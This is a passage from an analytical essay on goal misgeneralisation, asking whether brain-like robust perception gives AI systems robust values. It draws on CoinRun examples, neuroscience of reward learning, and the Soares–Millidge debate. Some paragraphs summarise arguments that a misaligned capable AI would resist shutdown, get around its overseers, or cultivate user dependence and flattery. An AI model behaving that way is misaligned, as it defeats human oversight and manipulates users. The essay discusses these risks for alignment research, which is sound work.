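| (0.2, 0.4), found by gradient descent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.045 |
| (0, 0.5), end only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |

The intended readout is the least stable of the three. When gradient descent starts from zero in a problem like this, it finds the shortest w that fits the data, and a shorter w gives a tighter bound. So the most stable readout here is a wrong one, and selecting for stability wouldn't have helped.

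The intended value doesn't appear anywhere in the bound, which is why the bound guarantees constancy and not correctness. If V* is the intended value of a scene, then

|V(φ + Δφ) − V*| ≤ |V(φ) − V*| + ‖w‖ · ‖Δφ‖.

Robust perception shrinks the term on the far right. The term before it is the agent's error when it sees perfectly, which is 0.8 for both places here. Real readouts usually aren't linear, but the same reasoning applies to any readout whose output changes at most K times as much as its input, with K in place of ‖w‖.

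The bound is also informative only about small changes. Separating the coin from the end is a large change, from (1, 2) to (1, 0), and the agent has to register it and still value the coin. In harder cases, the old features no longer describe the situation. *Value generalisation theory of change* calls this "model splintering", where a system moves to a new model of the world in which its old goals may not be well defined. For example, the household robot may have learned "finished with" from people living alone, and then encounter a cup that one person has put down and another is about to pick up.

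In this example, the visual system does have some influence over the goal, through feature salience. If the coin had strength 2 and the end strength 1, the same training would give the coin alone a value of 0.8 and the end alone a value of 0.2. In general, a feature with strength sᵢ ends up with a value of sᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared strengths. So a brain-like visual system that represented objects more strongly than places would probably help in CoinRun, but it would do harm if the designers wanted the agent to reach a place regardless of what was there. The effect depends on which features the system makes salient, and two equally robust visual systems could differ in that.

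### Underspecification

Machine-learning researchers call this general problem underspecification. A training task is underspecified if many different solutions do equally well on it, so something other than the task determines which one a system learns. D'Amour and colleagues made the standard case for its importance in 2020. They found, in several domains and with several types of input, that retraining a model with a different random seed can leave its ordinary test score the same but change how it performs on unfamiliar data (summarised in Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*).

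In the two-feature example, the random seed can change which goal the agent learns, because it sets the network's starting weights, among other things. If w starts at (0.8, −0.4) instead of zero, the same training on the same scenes ends at (1, 0), the intended goal. Once converged, the two agents give identical values on every training scene, so no test on those scenes could tell them apart. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw something similar in trained agents, whose preferences between two unfamiliar objects in a maze could change with the seed alone.

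More informative data solves the problem, while better perception doesn't. If the example also includes one scene with only the coin and a reward of 1, the readout has to satisfy w₁ = 1 as well as w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. So w₂ = 0, whatever the salience of the features or the starting weights. More scenes with the coin at the end would add no new constraint, however many there were. In practice, a single coin-only scene is rarely enough, because training stops at approximate solutions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that an agent pursuing the proxy can still count as near-optimal when scenes that distinguish the goal from the proxy are rare enough.

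Recognition is underspecified too, which is why a network can learn to recognise cows by the pasture around them. A V1-like front end seems to help because it biases the network towards solutions that ignore fine noise, as nearly every recognition task requires. For the common-cause version to work, something in brains would have to similarly favour the intended goal over its proxies across many tasks. Such a bias seems much harder to build in, since the coin is the right goal in one task and the end of the level could be the right goal in another.

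### Whether the world corrects goals

If a system's own experience corrected bad goals as it corrects bad beliefs, underspecification in training might not matter much. AI safety researchers disagree about this. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the pessimistic answer in 2022. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that at some point AI systems will become very capable far outside their training, and that their alignment, meaning their pursuit of what their designers intended, will not keep up. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

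1. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies every case of adding apples together.
2. What a system optimises for is a free parameter. Nothing comparable pulls it towards the objectives that its designers prefer.
3. A capable system with other objectives has reasons to resist shutdown and other limits, so increasing capability tends to break the safeguards that training put in place.
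4. So capabilities generalize further than alignment.

Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky put the argument in terms of feedback the same year. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, quotes the passage at length. A wrong belief leads a system to make wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief, but reality doesn't "hit back" in this way against a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. In CoinRun, training improves the agent's jumping because a badly timed jump kills the character and loses the reward, but the agent never lost any reward in training by running for the wall.

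Perception belongs mostly with beliefs and skills in this picture. If Soares is right, we should expect any highly capable system to see robustly whatever its goals, so its robust perception is no evidence of what those goals are. That fits the finding that large conventional classifiers can resist attacks without a copy of V1. His third premise makes this worse, since a system with the wrong objective would use its good perception to get around the people trying to limit it.

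Training also leaves many perceptual mistakes uncorrected, as with the cow and its pasture, so the contrast between beliefs and goals is less sharp than this suggests. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, a later essay from the company Goodfire AI that sides with Soares, looks at what happens after training. In its first example, a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with a 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, which gives the model a reason to track down the mistake. In the second, flawed training has taught a model to value seeming nice and making people dependent on it. If the model notices its desire for people's dependence, it can judge that desire only by its other desires, and nothing outside the model shows that the desire is a mistake. The essay allows that a model might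 want to have the values its trainers intended, but training would first have to instil *that* desire accurately.

According to the essay, human raters may reward agreeableness over sincerity. If they do, a model with exactly the right values would score worse than a flatterer. This problem goes beyond underspecification, because training would favour the wrong goal instead of merely failing to rule it out. In CoinRun, a milder case, the reward was correct but the agent still learned the wrong goal.

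Beren Millidge defends the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He treats alignment largely as the ability to judge outcomes, and argues that judging is easy. Part of his evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is often just a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of the large model's internal states. From this he infers that judging outcomes should generalize further and more robustly than achieving them.

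The review of the dispute gives the example of a person who can be firmly against making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. If people can pass on their preferences to an AI system at all, they can pass on preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. When the system is unsure, it can ask or act cautiously.

A single linear layer on a model's internal states is exactly the readout V = w · φ, so Millidge's argument does give good representations a role in learning values. If φ already contains the features that people care about, a small number of judgements might be enough to determine w. This supports the enabling version to some extent, or at least a related version in which good features make values easier to learn. It doesn't support the direct version, because even an easily learned readout needs examples that distinguish the intended goal from its proxies. The two-feature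 readout is very simple and its features are perfect, but it still gets the wrong answer because the training scenes don't separate the coin from the end.

CoinRun's critic was also a small readout on a shared representation, and it assigned value to the wall. This is fairly weak evidence against Millidge, since the critic's features came from one game with one source of reward. A language model learns from a huge range of text, and people can judge its outputs in many different situations, so more of the relevant proxies should diverge from the intended goal somewhere in training. The actor's behaviour is a bigger problem for him. The actor ran through the wall every time, past the point the critic rated highest, and Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch between actor and critic could produce the wrong behaviour even if the critic had learned the true value.

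The reviewer attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Optimists tend to imagine that people are involved at nearly every step and can say what they prefer whenever something new comes up. In the two-feature example, this would mean adding a scene with only the coin as soon as the coin moves. Pessimists imagine a system that comes up with ideas, keeps the ones that work and builds on them by itself. It keeps changing its own options and concepts, which creates a distribution shift with nobody there to supply the missing examples. The reviewer doubts that people will stay closely involved and is mostly pessimistic.

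Soares's wider forecast is difficult to test. He says in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions wouldn't be much evidence against it, and he admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. But the case against the direct version requires only the more modest claim that rewards don't determine the goal when the intended goal and a proxy lead to the same actions. CoinRun supports that claim whether or not capabilities leap ahead as Soares expects. Millidge could accept it and reply that human feedback will usually cover enough situations to settle the goal.

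### What evolution suggests about brains

Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, partly by making food and sex pleasant. When humans became able to reason about almost anything, they went to the Moon and invented condoms, but they did not start wanting to maximise their descendants. If evolution counts as the designer, this example makes it harder to infer robust values from robust perception, because human eyes cope with electric light and motorways despite evolving long before either, while human desires have drifted far from what they were selected for.

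Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, as the review summarises them, read the same history differently. They think humans have turned out fairly well by evolution's standard, since humans haven't gone extinct and most are still motivated to have children. Kaj Sotala replies, according to the review, that evolution gave people particular drives and that these still work, because people still like sweet food and sex. By that standard, human goals have held up rather well. The reviewer doesn't think evolution is a very close analogy to training an AI system, and prefers to compare the system's learning with what a person learns in a lifetime, guided by innate drives. A brain-like model's goals would then depend a good deal on where its rewards come from and how it attaches them to what it perceives.

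## Whether the brain learns values the way it learns to recognise objects

The common-cause version holds that one property of brains makes both their perception and their values robust. The obvious candidate is the way brains learn. If a child learns to like oranges by much the same process as she learns to recognise them, whatever makes her recognition robust might also make her liking robust. Neuroscientists have studied both kinds of learning in detail, though mostly in monkeys and rats.

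### How the visual system learns which differences to ignore

Object recognition depends largely on the ventral visual stream, the chain of areas that runs from V1 to IT. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) explain in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* that recognition is hard mainly because no object ever looks quite the same twice. Images of a car, for example, differ in position, distance, angle, lighting and background. The viewer has to give all these images the same label without confusing them with images of other objects.

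DiCarlo and colleagues describe the solution geometrically. The activity of a thousand neurons is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the points for all possible views of one object form a curved surface. In the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled together. In IT they are flatter and further apart, so a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, followed by a threshold, can separate cars from everything else. The stream only changes the form of the information already in the retina so that a simple readout can use it.

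Pooling is one mechanism that helps with this. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* describes a model by Riesenhuber and Poggio in which some cells detect a particular combination of features and others take the maximum over several such detectors. Suppose three cells detect the same edge at neighbouring positions and respond with strengths 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The pooling cell takes the maximum, 0.9. When the edge moves one step, the three responses become 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and the pooling cell still gives 0.9. Repeating this over several stages produces tolerance to larger changes.

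Pooling works only if the brain pools the right responses, and it may use temporal continuity to find them. Objects rarely vanish or turn into other objects, so two images that arrive a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) tested this idea on 174 people online. They saw pairs of images in quick succession, each image for a tenth of a second. In the normal pairs, a face changed size, and in the swapped pairs, it also became a different face.

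The normal pairs made people better at telling the large faces apart, and the swapped pairs made them worse. The effects levelled off after about 800 pairs, and performance hardly changed for faces that had not appeared in the pairs. Nobody had told the participants which images belonged together. Jia and colleagues could predict most of the direction, size and timing of these changes from earlier recordings of how single neurons in monkey IT respond to similar exposure. The invariance this kind of learning produces depends on the viewer's experience, so misleading experience, such as the swapped pairs, can produce a wrong one.

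A third proposal is that the visual system learns by predicting its natural input. Representing an object separately from its position and lighting helps with prediction, because the object stays the same while these change. The straight paths that Toosi and Issa found in robust networks would help too, since a straight path is easy to extend. There is some evidence that the visual cortex learns which objects tend to follow one another. In *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape*, much of people's ventral visual cortex represented both the identity of objects and the groups in which they tended to appear, although the order of the objects was irrelevant to the task. Such learning probably doesn't fully explain invariance, but *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* cites behavioural and neural evidence that invariance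 comes at least partly from experience with natural scenes.

Pooling, continuity and prediction don't require reward. Li and DiCarlo (2012), in *Neuronal Learning of Invariant Object Representation in the Ventral Visual Stream*, tested whether reward still affects learning. They altered the continuity of what monkeys saw and measured how IT neurons changed. The rate of change didn't depend on the size of the reward or on whether it coincided with the images. Li and DiCarlo concluded that the ventral stream builds its invariance without supervision, from all visual experience.

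That conclusion may be too strong. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons, objects that an effect can require some reward even if it does not depend on the reward's amount or timing. It also cites evidence from Yamashita and colleagues that, in some circumstances, animals acquire invariance only through rewarded discrimination, not mere exposure. More recently, *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* compared untrained macaques with macaques trained to discriminate objects. The trained monkeys' inferior temporal neurons separated the objects better and responded more invariantly. Artificial networks that learned the task by gradient descent changed in much the same way.

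Reward can even affect V1, at least in mice. In *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, mice saw the same striped pattern repeatedly for several days. Its representation in V1 became stronger if they received rewards during the sessions, even at random moments, but not if they received none. So rewards influence how salient a visual feature is, and learning to see is not entirely separate from learning to value.

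### How the brain attaches value to what it sees

The standard account of value learning begins with a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It describes how an animal learns that cues, such as a tone or a light, predict food. After each trial, the strength Vᵢ of every cue that was present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV).

Here αᵢ is the salience of the cue, β is a learning rate that depends on the reward, and λ is the maximum associative strength that the reward can support, which is zero when no reward comes. ΣV is the total associative strength of all the cues present, so the term in brackets is the difference between the reward and what the animal expected, and learning stops when that difference is zero.

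Suppose a tone and a light always appear together before food. Let λ and β both be 1, and let the tone have a salience of 0.3 and the light 0.1.

| Trial | Error before learning | Tone afterwards | Light afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.784 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.000 |

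Each cue gets credit in proportion to its salience. If only the light mattered, the animal hasn't learned this, and more trials with both cues won't help, just as more levels with the coin beside the wall wouldn't have helped the CoinRun agent.

The rule also explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If an animal first learns that the tone alone predicts the reward, V for the tone reaches 1. When the light is then added to the tone, the error is already zero, so V for the light barely rises, even though the animal can see the light and it precedes every reward from then on.

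In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal in the brain that behaves much like this error. They recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before it, the neurons fired at the cue and hardly at all at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual level at the moment when it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague described this pattern with a rule that, unlike Rescorla and Wagner's, follows expectations from moment to moment:

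δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the animal expects from its present situation, r is the reward it receives now, V(s′) is the reward it expects from the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. A burst corresponds to a positive δ and a dip to a negative one.

Dopamine is thought to drive learning by changing the synapses between the cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions.

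Each neuron in the striatum receives input from thousands of cortical neurons. When a cortical neuron helps to excite a striatal neuron and dopamine arrives within a second or two, the synapse between them changes. A burst of dopamine tends to strengthen synapses in the pathway that promotes an action and weaken those in the pathway that restrains it. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) sends connections to the striatum, so the striatum can attach value to an already fairly invariant description of an object.

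Some researchers dispute that dopamine is a teaching signal. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence, added a study of animals depleted of dopamine, and concluded that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning about it. They argued that it controls how strongly a reward attracts the animal at the time, which they call incentive salience or "wanting". Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, treat liking, wanting and learning as three separable processes. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) found evidence against the strong claim that dopamine plays no part in learning. They used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived during a blocking procedure, and the rats then learned about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked. Dopamine may well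 contribute to both learning and wanting.

### Comparing the two

| | Recognising objects | Valuing them |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Mostly the visual input itself | Reward or punishment, compared with what the animal expected |
| Amount of data | More than 100,000 glances a day | Often tens of pairings, sometimes one |
| Main site of change | The ventral stream, up to IT | Synapses from cortex to striatum, with the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex also involved |
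| What counts as an error | Treating one object as two or two as one, or mispredicting the next image | Getting more or less reward than expected |

DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that the eyes rest on each point for 200 to 500 milliseconds, which works out to between about 115,000 and 290,000 glances over 16 waking hours. The visual system can learn from each one, even if nothing good or bad happens. Rewards are much rarer. An animal that falls ill after eating something may avoid its taste after that single experience, which is useful but leaves little chance to discover which feature of the food was responsible.

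A defender of the common-cause version could point to the last row and say that, if the predictive account of vision is right, the brain learns from prediction errors in both cases. But the errors are measured against different things. The brain checks its visual predictions against the image that arrives, and its reward predictions against a score that the animal's own reward system produces. If that system scores sugar highly, a child who learns to seek out sweets has made no error by this measure, whatever her parents intended.

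Temporal continuity would be a bad guide to value. As someone drinks a cup of coffee, the full cup and the empty one appear in an unbroken sequence, so a visual system that learns from continuity will come to treat them as the same object. That is correct for recognising cups, but a system clearing tables needs to value the two differently, because it should take away only the empty one. So learning from temporal continuity, which has the best experimental support as a source of perceptual invariance, doesn't look like a source of good values.

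One kind of visual learning resembles value learning. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* modelled how people learn to identify unfamiliar objects. Models that kept a fixed visual representation and adjusted only one layer of connections on top of it predicted the human results surprisingly well, including which objects people found hard. Learning to name a new object may therefore be much like learning its worth, because both fit a simple readout to existing features. But robustness to position, size and lighting comes mostly from those features, which both readouts would use but neither kind of learning would produce.

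### What value takes from vision

Sharing those features still matters a good deal. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* explains why the brain's reward areas benefit from invariant input. If the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala learn to associate a face with reward, and their input is the same from every angle, the association will carry over to views the animal has never seen. This is good support for the enabling version, although a mistaken association would carry over just as well.

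Value also spreads to things that are merely similar. In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed that generalisation follows one law across many species and kinds of stimulus. If an animal has learned to respond to one item, the probability that it responds to another falls off exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

Researchers infer this psychological distance from which items the animal confuses or treats alike, and k sets how quickly the response fades with distance. With k = 0.7, an item one unit away gets about half the response and an item two units away about a quarter. Shepard derived the law from a problem that every learner faces. An animal that has eaten one good berry doesn't know how wide the range of good berries is. If it averages over the possible widths, it should expect similar berries to be good and less similar ones to be less likely to be good, with the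 likelihood falling roughly exponentially with distance.

Under the law, how an animal represents things strongly affects what it will value in new situations, because changing the distances between representations changes which things a learned value spreads to. If a brain-like model had human-like distances, it would probably generalise its values in a more human way. But similar appearance is an imperfect guide to similar value. The death cap looks much like several edible mushrooms, so mushroom gatherers have to learn a sharp boundary between things that look only slightly different.

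The most detailed evidence on how people turn visual features into value comes from art. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023), six people each rated 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3 in a brain scanner. The researchers tried to predict the ratings with a weighted sum of each painting's features, a linear value readout like the one in the example with the coin and the end of the level. Some features were simple, such as average hue and contrast. People with experience of art scored the more abstract ones, such as how concrete or dynamic the painting was. The weights differed from person to person but were the same for every painting.

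The sum predicted all six people's ratings better than chance. So did VGG16, an object-recognition network that Iigaya and colleagues trained further on ratings. Early visual areas of the brain mainly represented the simple features, and later areas increasingly represented the abstract ones. The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, represented the ratings most strongly. While people looked at a painting, activity there was coupled with activity in parietal and lateral prefrontal areas that also represented the features, but hardly at all with activity in the visual areas. The analysis is correlational, so it can't show which way the information flowed.

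These results support the idea that recognition and valuation share features. They don't show that the brain learns the weights as it learns the features, and VGG16 is some evidence against that, since it had to be trained a second time, with a different signal, before it could predict what people liked. In the group's earlier behavioural work, the features accounted for only roughly a fifth of the variation in ratings. John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, suggests in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the rest may depend on what a painting means to someone and on their past experience. An earlier version of the brain study, *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (2020), places more emphasis on what people have in common, because the model could also predict ratings across individuals.

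The weights also depend on what kind of thing a person is judging. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* measured how the same simple features affected people's liking for fractal images, faces and snacks. People preferred faces with more saturated colours, for example, but had no such preference for fractals or snacks. A readout that learned to value saturation from faces would therefore misjudge snacks, even with perfect colour perception.

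### Evidence from brain damage

If recognition and valuation were separate, brain damage should sometimes impair one and spare the other. Recordings from monkeys give some reason to expect this. *Hippocampal Discoveries* reports that Rolls, Judge and Sanghera found IT neurons that kept responding to the sight of a food after the monkey had eaten its fill. When the experimenters swapped which of two objects earned a reward, the neurons kept responding to the same objects as before. The neurons seem to represent what an object is, with its worth represented at later stages such as the orbitofrontal cortex.

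People with visual agnosia can see but can't recognise objects by sight. In the 1980s, Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch described H.J.A., a man who developed the condition after a stroke but could still draw objects from memory and identify many of them by touch. Case reports on agnosia mostly describe what patients can identify and include much less about what they prefer, so they are fairly weak evidence for the natural assumption that patients' values stay intact.

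Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, tends to have the opposite effect. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, E.V.R., who had lost much of this area in an operation for a tumour. He still scored very highly on intelligence tests, but his decisions about money, work and marriage became disastrous. A single patient's life can go wrong for many reasons, so a 2007 experiment by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah is more informative. They asked 21 people with frontal damage and 19 healthy people to choose repeatedly between pairs of items. Those with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often, for instance by choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A. Patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes chose as consistently as the healthy participants.

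The patients probably had no serious difficulty recognising things, because the damage spared the visual cortex and ordinary clinical tests would reveal such a problem. Subtler changes in perception are harder to exclude. Vaidya, Sefranek and Fellows reported in 2018 that ventromedial damage altered how much particular attributes of paintings contributed to patients' ratings. The patients might have given those attributes less weight, or they might have noticed them less. Either way, this is the best evidence from human patients that valuation can be impaired while vision still works well.

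Klüver–Bucy syndrome may be an even more dramatic example, but it is harder to interpret. In the late 1930s, Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from rhesus monkeys. The monkeys became tame, approached snakes without fear and put inedible objects in their mouths. The operation also removed IT, and Klüver and Bucy described the monkeys as suffering from "psychic blindness". The monkeys may have approached snakes because they had lost their fear or because they no longer recognised them as snakes.

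Smaller operations partly separated these explanations. Lawrence Weiskrantz showed in 1956 that removing the amygdala was enough to make monkeys less fearful, while other researchers found that damage to IT impaired visual discrimination. But Horel, Keating and Misantone reported in 1975 that destroying either the temporal neocortex or the amygdala could produce part of the syndrome. One reading is that the amygdala can't assign the right value without good visual input, as the enabling version would predict.

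In 1961, John Downer used a monkey as its own control. He cut the connections between the two hemispheres, and the crossing fibres of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He then damaged the front of one temporal lobe, including the amygdala. The monkey was calm when it saw people through the eye on the damaged side, but reacted with its usual hostility when it saw them through the other eye on the same day. The damage wasn't limited to the amygdala, so it may have affected recognition, but the visual areas further back were still in place.

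Much of this evidence comes from a few animals or patients. Sarma and colleagues propose that researchers identify the findings about human values that many others depend on, and try to replicate them before anyone uses them to design AI systems. That seems wise, particularly for results that entered textbooks because of one or two striking cases.

### Preferring something that was never there

Healthy animals can also pursue the wrong thing. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In experiments that Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck published in 1950, chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it exaggerates the features that trigger a response and so draws a stronger response than the natural object.

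The experiment doesn't establish that the chicks' perception was good in the relevant sense, although it is often described as a case of good eyesight serving a misdirected drive. A newly hatched chick may have no idea of a parent beyond a thin moving thing with a contrasting patch. If so, it has recognised the rod as a very good example of the only category it has. The chicks' preference is also largely inborn, so it is weak evidence about how brains learn values.

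In 1959, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not at lights of slightly longer wavelengths. When he later offered a range of colours, the pigeons pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which is greener than the rewarded colour and further from the unrewarded ones. They could clearly tell the colours apart, since that was how they had learned the task. But they had learned something closer to "greener is better" than "this colour is good". Both rules fitted the training, and sharper colour vision wouldn't have helped the pigeons work out which one Hanson intended.

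### The salt lever

In all these cases, the value is wrong, or at least odd. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an animal that valued something correctly, and whose valuation changed sharply while its surroundings stayed the same.

The 12 rats learned about three metal levers. One came out of the wall with its own sound just before a tube delivered a salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a sugar solution. The third lever predicted neither solution. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled at the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

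One night, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state none of them had experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. The salt had always tasted disgusting to them, so they couldn't have learned from experience that it was now good.

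The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this by itself. If the lever had a value of −1 at the end of training, it should still have had a value of −1 the next morning and risen only after new pairings with salt that now tasted pleasant. Robinson and Berridge instead use a model that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues set out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the present state of the body alters the value as the animal meets the cue. Leaving aside rewards that come later, the value of the cue is

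Ṽ = r + log κ,

where r is the value from training and κ stands for the current bodily state. In the training state, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the lever keeps its value of −1. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, then log κ is about 3 and the lever is suddenly worth about 2. The adjustment has to be specific to salt, because the other levers did not become more attractive.

The rats' responses to those other levers are also the best evidence that their perception was intact. The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the one that predicted nothing, so they must still have told the three apart. Robinson and Berridge allow that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive, but that wouldn't explain why only their response to the salt lever changed. The cue included a sound and a place as well as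 the sight of a lever, so the result is about perception in general, not only vision.

Once the rats' salt levels had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the solution since the day they were salt-deficient. Earlier studies, which the 2009 paper cites as support for its model, had found something similar with flavours. Rats that had learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt sought out that taste when they became salt-deficient, even when it contained no salt.

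Bodily state affects the dopamine neurons too. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt reduced their firing in rats with normal salt levels, but after sodium depletion it produced peaks even larger than those for sugar. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* builds such effects into a model of the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, so that hunger or thirst changes which action the animal selects. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the general idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, who argued in the 1970s and 1980s that how strongly a cue motivates an animal depends on what the cue predicts and what the animal currently needs.

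With a readout of the form V(φ(x)), the same representation always gets the same value. The rat needs something more like V(φ(x), m), where m is the state of its body. The lever looked the same on both days and φ(x) could stay the same, but m had changed. A rat that kept valuing the lever as before would have missed the salt it needed. Invariant perception let the rat recognise the lever, but knowing when to stop avoiding it also depended on m.

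To succeed, the rats had to remember that the lever predicted saltiness, not just that it was bad. Even this ability is limited, as Robinson and Berridge note. In other experiments, salt-deprived rats failed to choose an action that had earlier produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. Those rats had to choose by remembering how good the outcome had been, whereas the lever could attract a rat directly. The same need can therefore change one kind of valuation immediately and leave another out of date, so it is hard to treat the brain's way of learning values as a single property that a network could copy.

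Robinson and Berridge argue that if a change of state can make a cue for something disgusting attractive, then in people, drugs and repeated exposure to them might make cues for already pleasant things compulsively attractive. An addict could then want a drug while knowing that taking it will be unpleasant. The addict's values would have failed even though they recognised the drug correctly, and this would have happened in the kind of brain whose robustness the common-cause version relies on.

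## Whether human-like representations help a system learn human values

It is therefore doubtful that we should copy the way the brain attaches value. But Shepard's law suggests that a system could learn its values by some other method and still generalise them in a more human way if it represents the world as people do. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) makes the strongest case for this idea.

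They imagine a robot assistant that learns from its owner's feedback. When the robot steals some candy, the owner penalises it and wants it to conclude that other harmful acts are bad too, without having to try them. Researchers call doing little harm while learning "safe exploration". Whether the robot reaches the right conclusion depends on which other acts it represents as similar to stealing candy.

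### Learning values from similarities

Wynn and colleagues give each learner a fixed representation and let it learn only the value readout. They supply the representation as a table with one similarity score for every pair of actions, which mathematicians call a kernel. The learners they use need nothing more than this. If k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) is the similarity of two actions, then the shortest readout that best fits the known ratings is always a weighted sum of the known actions, w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ). The value of a new action x is then

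V(x) = w · φ(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

So each known action contributes to the value of the new one, and it contributes more if the two are more similar. When the learner fits the known ratings exactly, its predictions for new actions are

ŷ = K\*ᵀK⁻¹y.

Here y lists the known ratings, K holds the similarities among the known actions, and K\* holds the similarities between known and new actions. Multiplying by K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so two nearly identical known actions don't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

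The formula applies to the earlier example with the coin and the end of the level. The training scene was φ = (1, 2), so its similarity to itself is 1² + 2² = 5. Its similarity to the coin alone, (1, 0), is 1, and its similarity to the end alone, (0, 2), is 4. The training scene has a known value of 1, so the formula gives the coin a value of 1/5 = 0.2 and the end a value of 4/5 = 0.8, the same values that gradient descent gave. The agent preferred the end because, in its representation, the end alone resembled the training scenes more than the coin alone did.

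### Two known actions and a new one

The experiment's actions include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, buying a coffee, and refusing to pay a taxi driver. Suppose a learner knows how people rate the first two and has to predict the third. The ratings and similarities here are invented. Suppose people rate the theft 10 out of 100 and the coffee 70, or −40 and 20 relative to the midpoint of 50. Each action has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the theft and the coffee have a similarity of 0.2 to each other.

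1. K⁻¹y gives the theft a weight of (−40 − 0.2 × 20) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ −45.8. It gives the coffee a weight of (20 + 0.2 × 40) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 29.2.
2. A learner with human-like similarities treats refusing to pay as 0.8 similar to the theft and 0.3 similar to buying coffee. It predicts 0.8 × (−45.8) + 0.3 × 29.2 ≈ −28, which is a rating of about 22.
3. Another learner groups actions by topic, and taxis and coffee are both things people pay for on the way to work. Its similarities are 0.2 to the theft and 0.7 to the coffee. It predicts 0.2 × (−45.8) + 0.7 × 29.2 ≈ 11, which is a rating of about 61.

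Both learners reproduce the two known ratings perfectly, but the second approves of cheating the taxi driver.

The prediction changes in proportion to any error in K\*. If the first learner's value for the similarity between the theft and the unpaid taxi is off by 0.1, its prediction moves by about 4.6 points. The same error in the similarity between the two known actions moves it by only about 2 points. Wynn and colleagues also derive this pattern for simplified cases with any number of actions, where the prediction error grows as the learner's similarities depart from the human ones and depends more on comparisons between new and known actions than on comparisons among the known ones.

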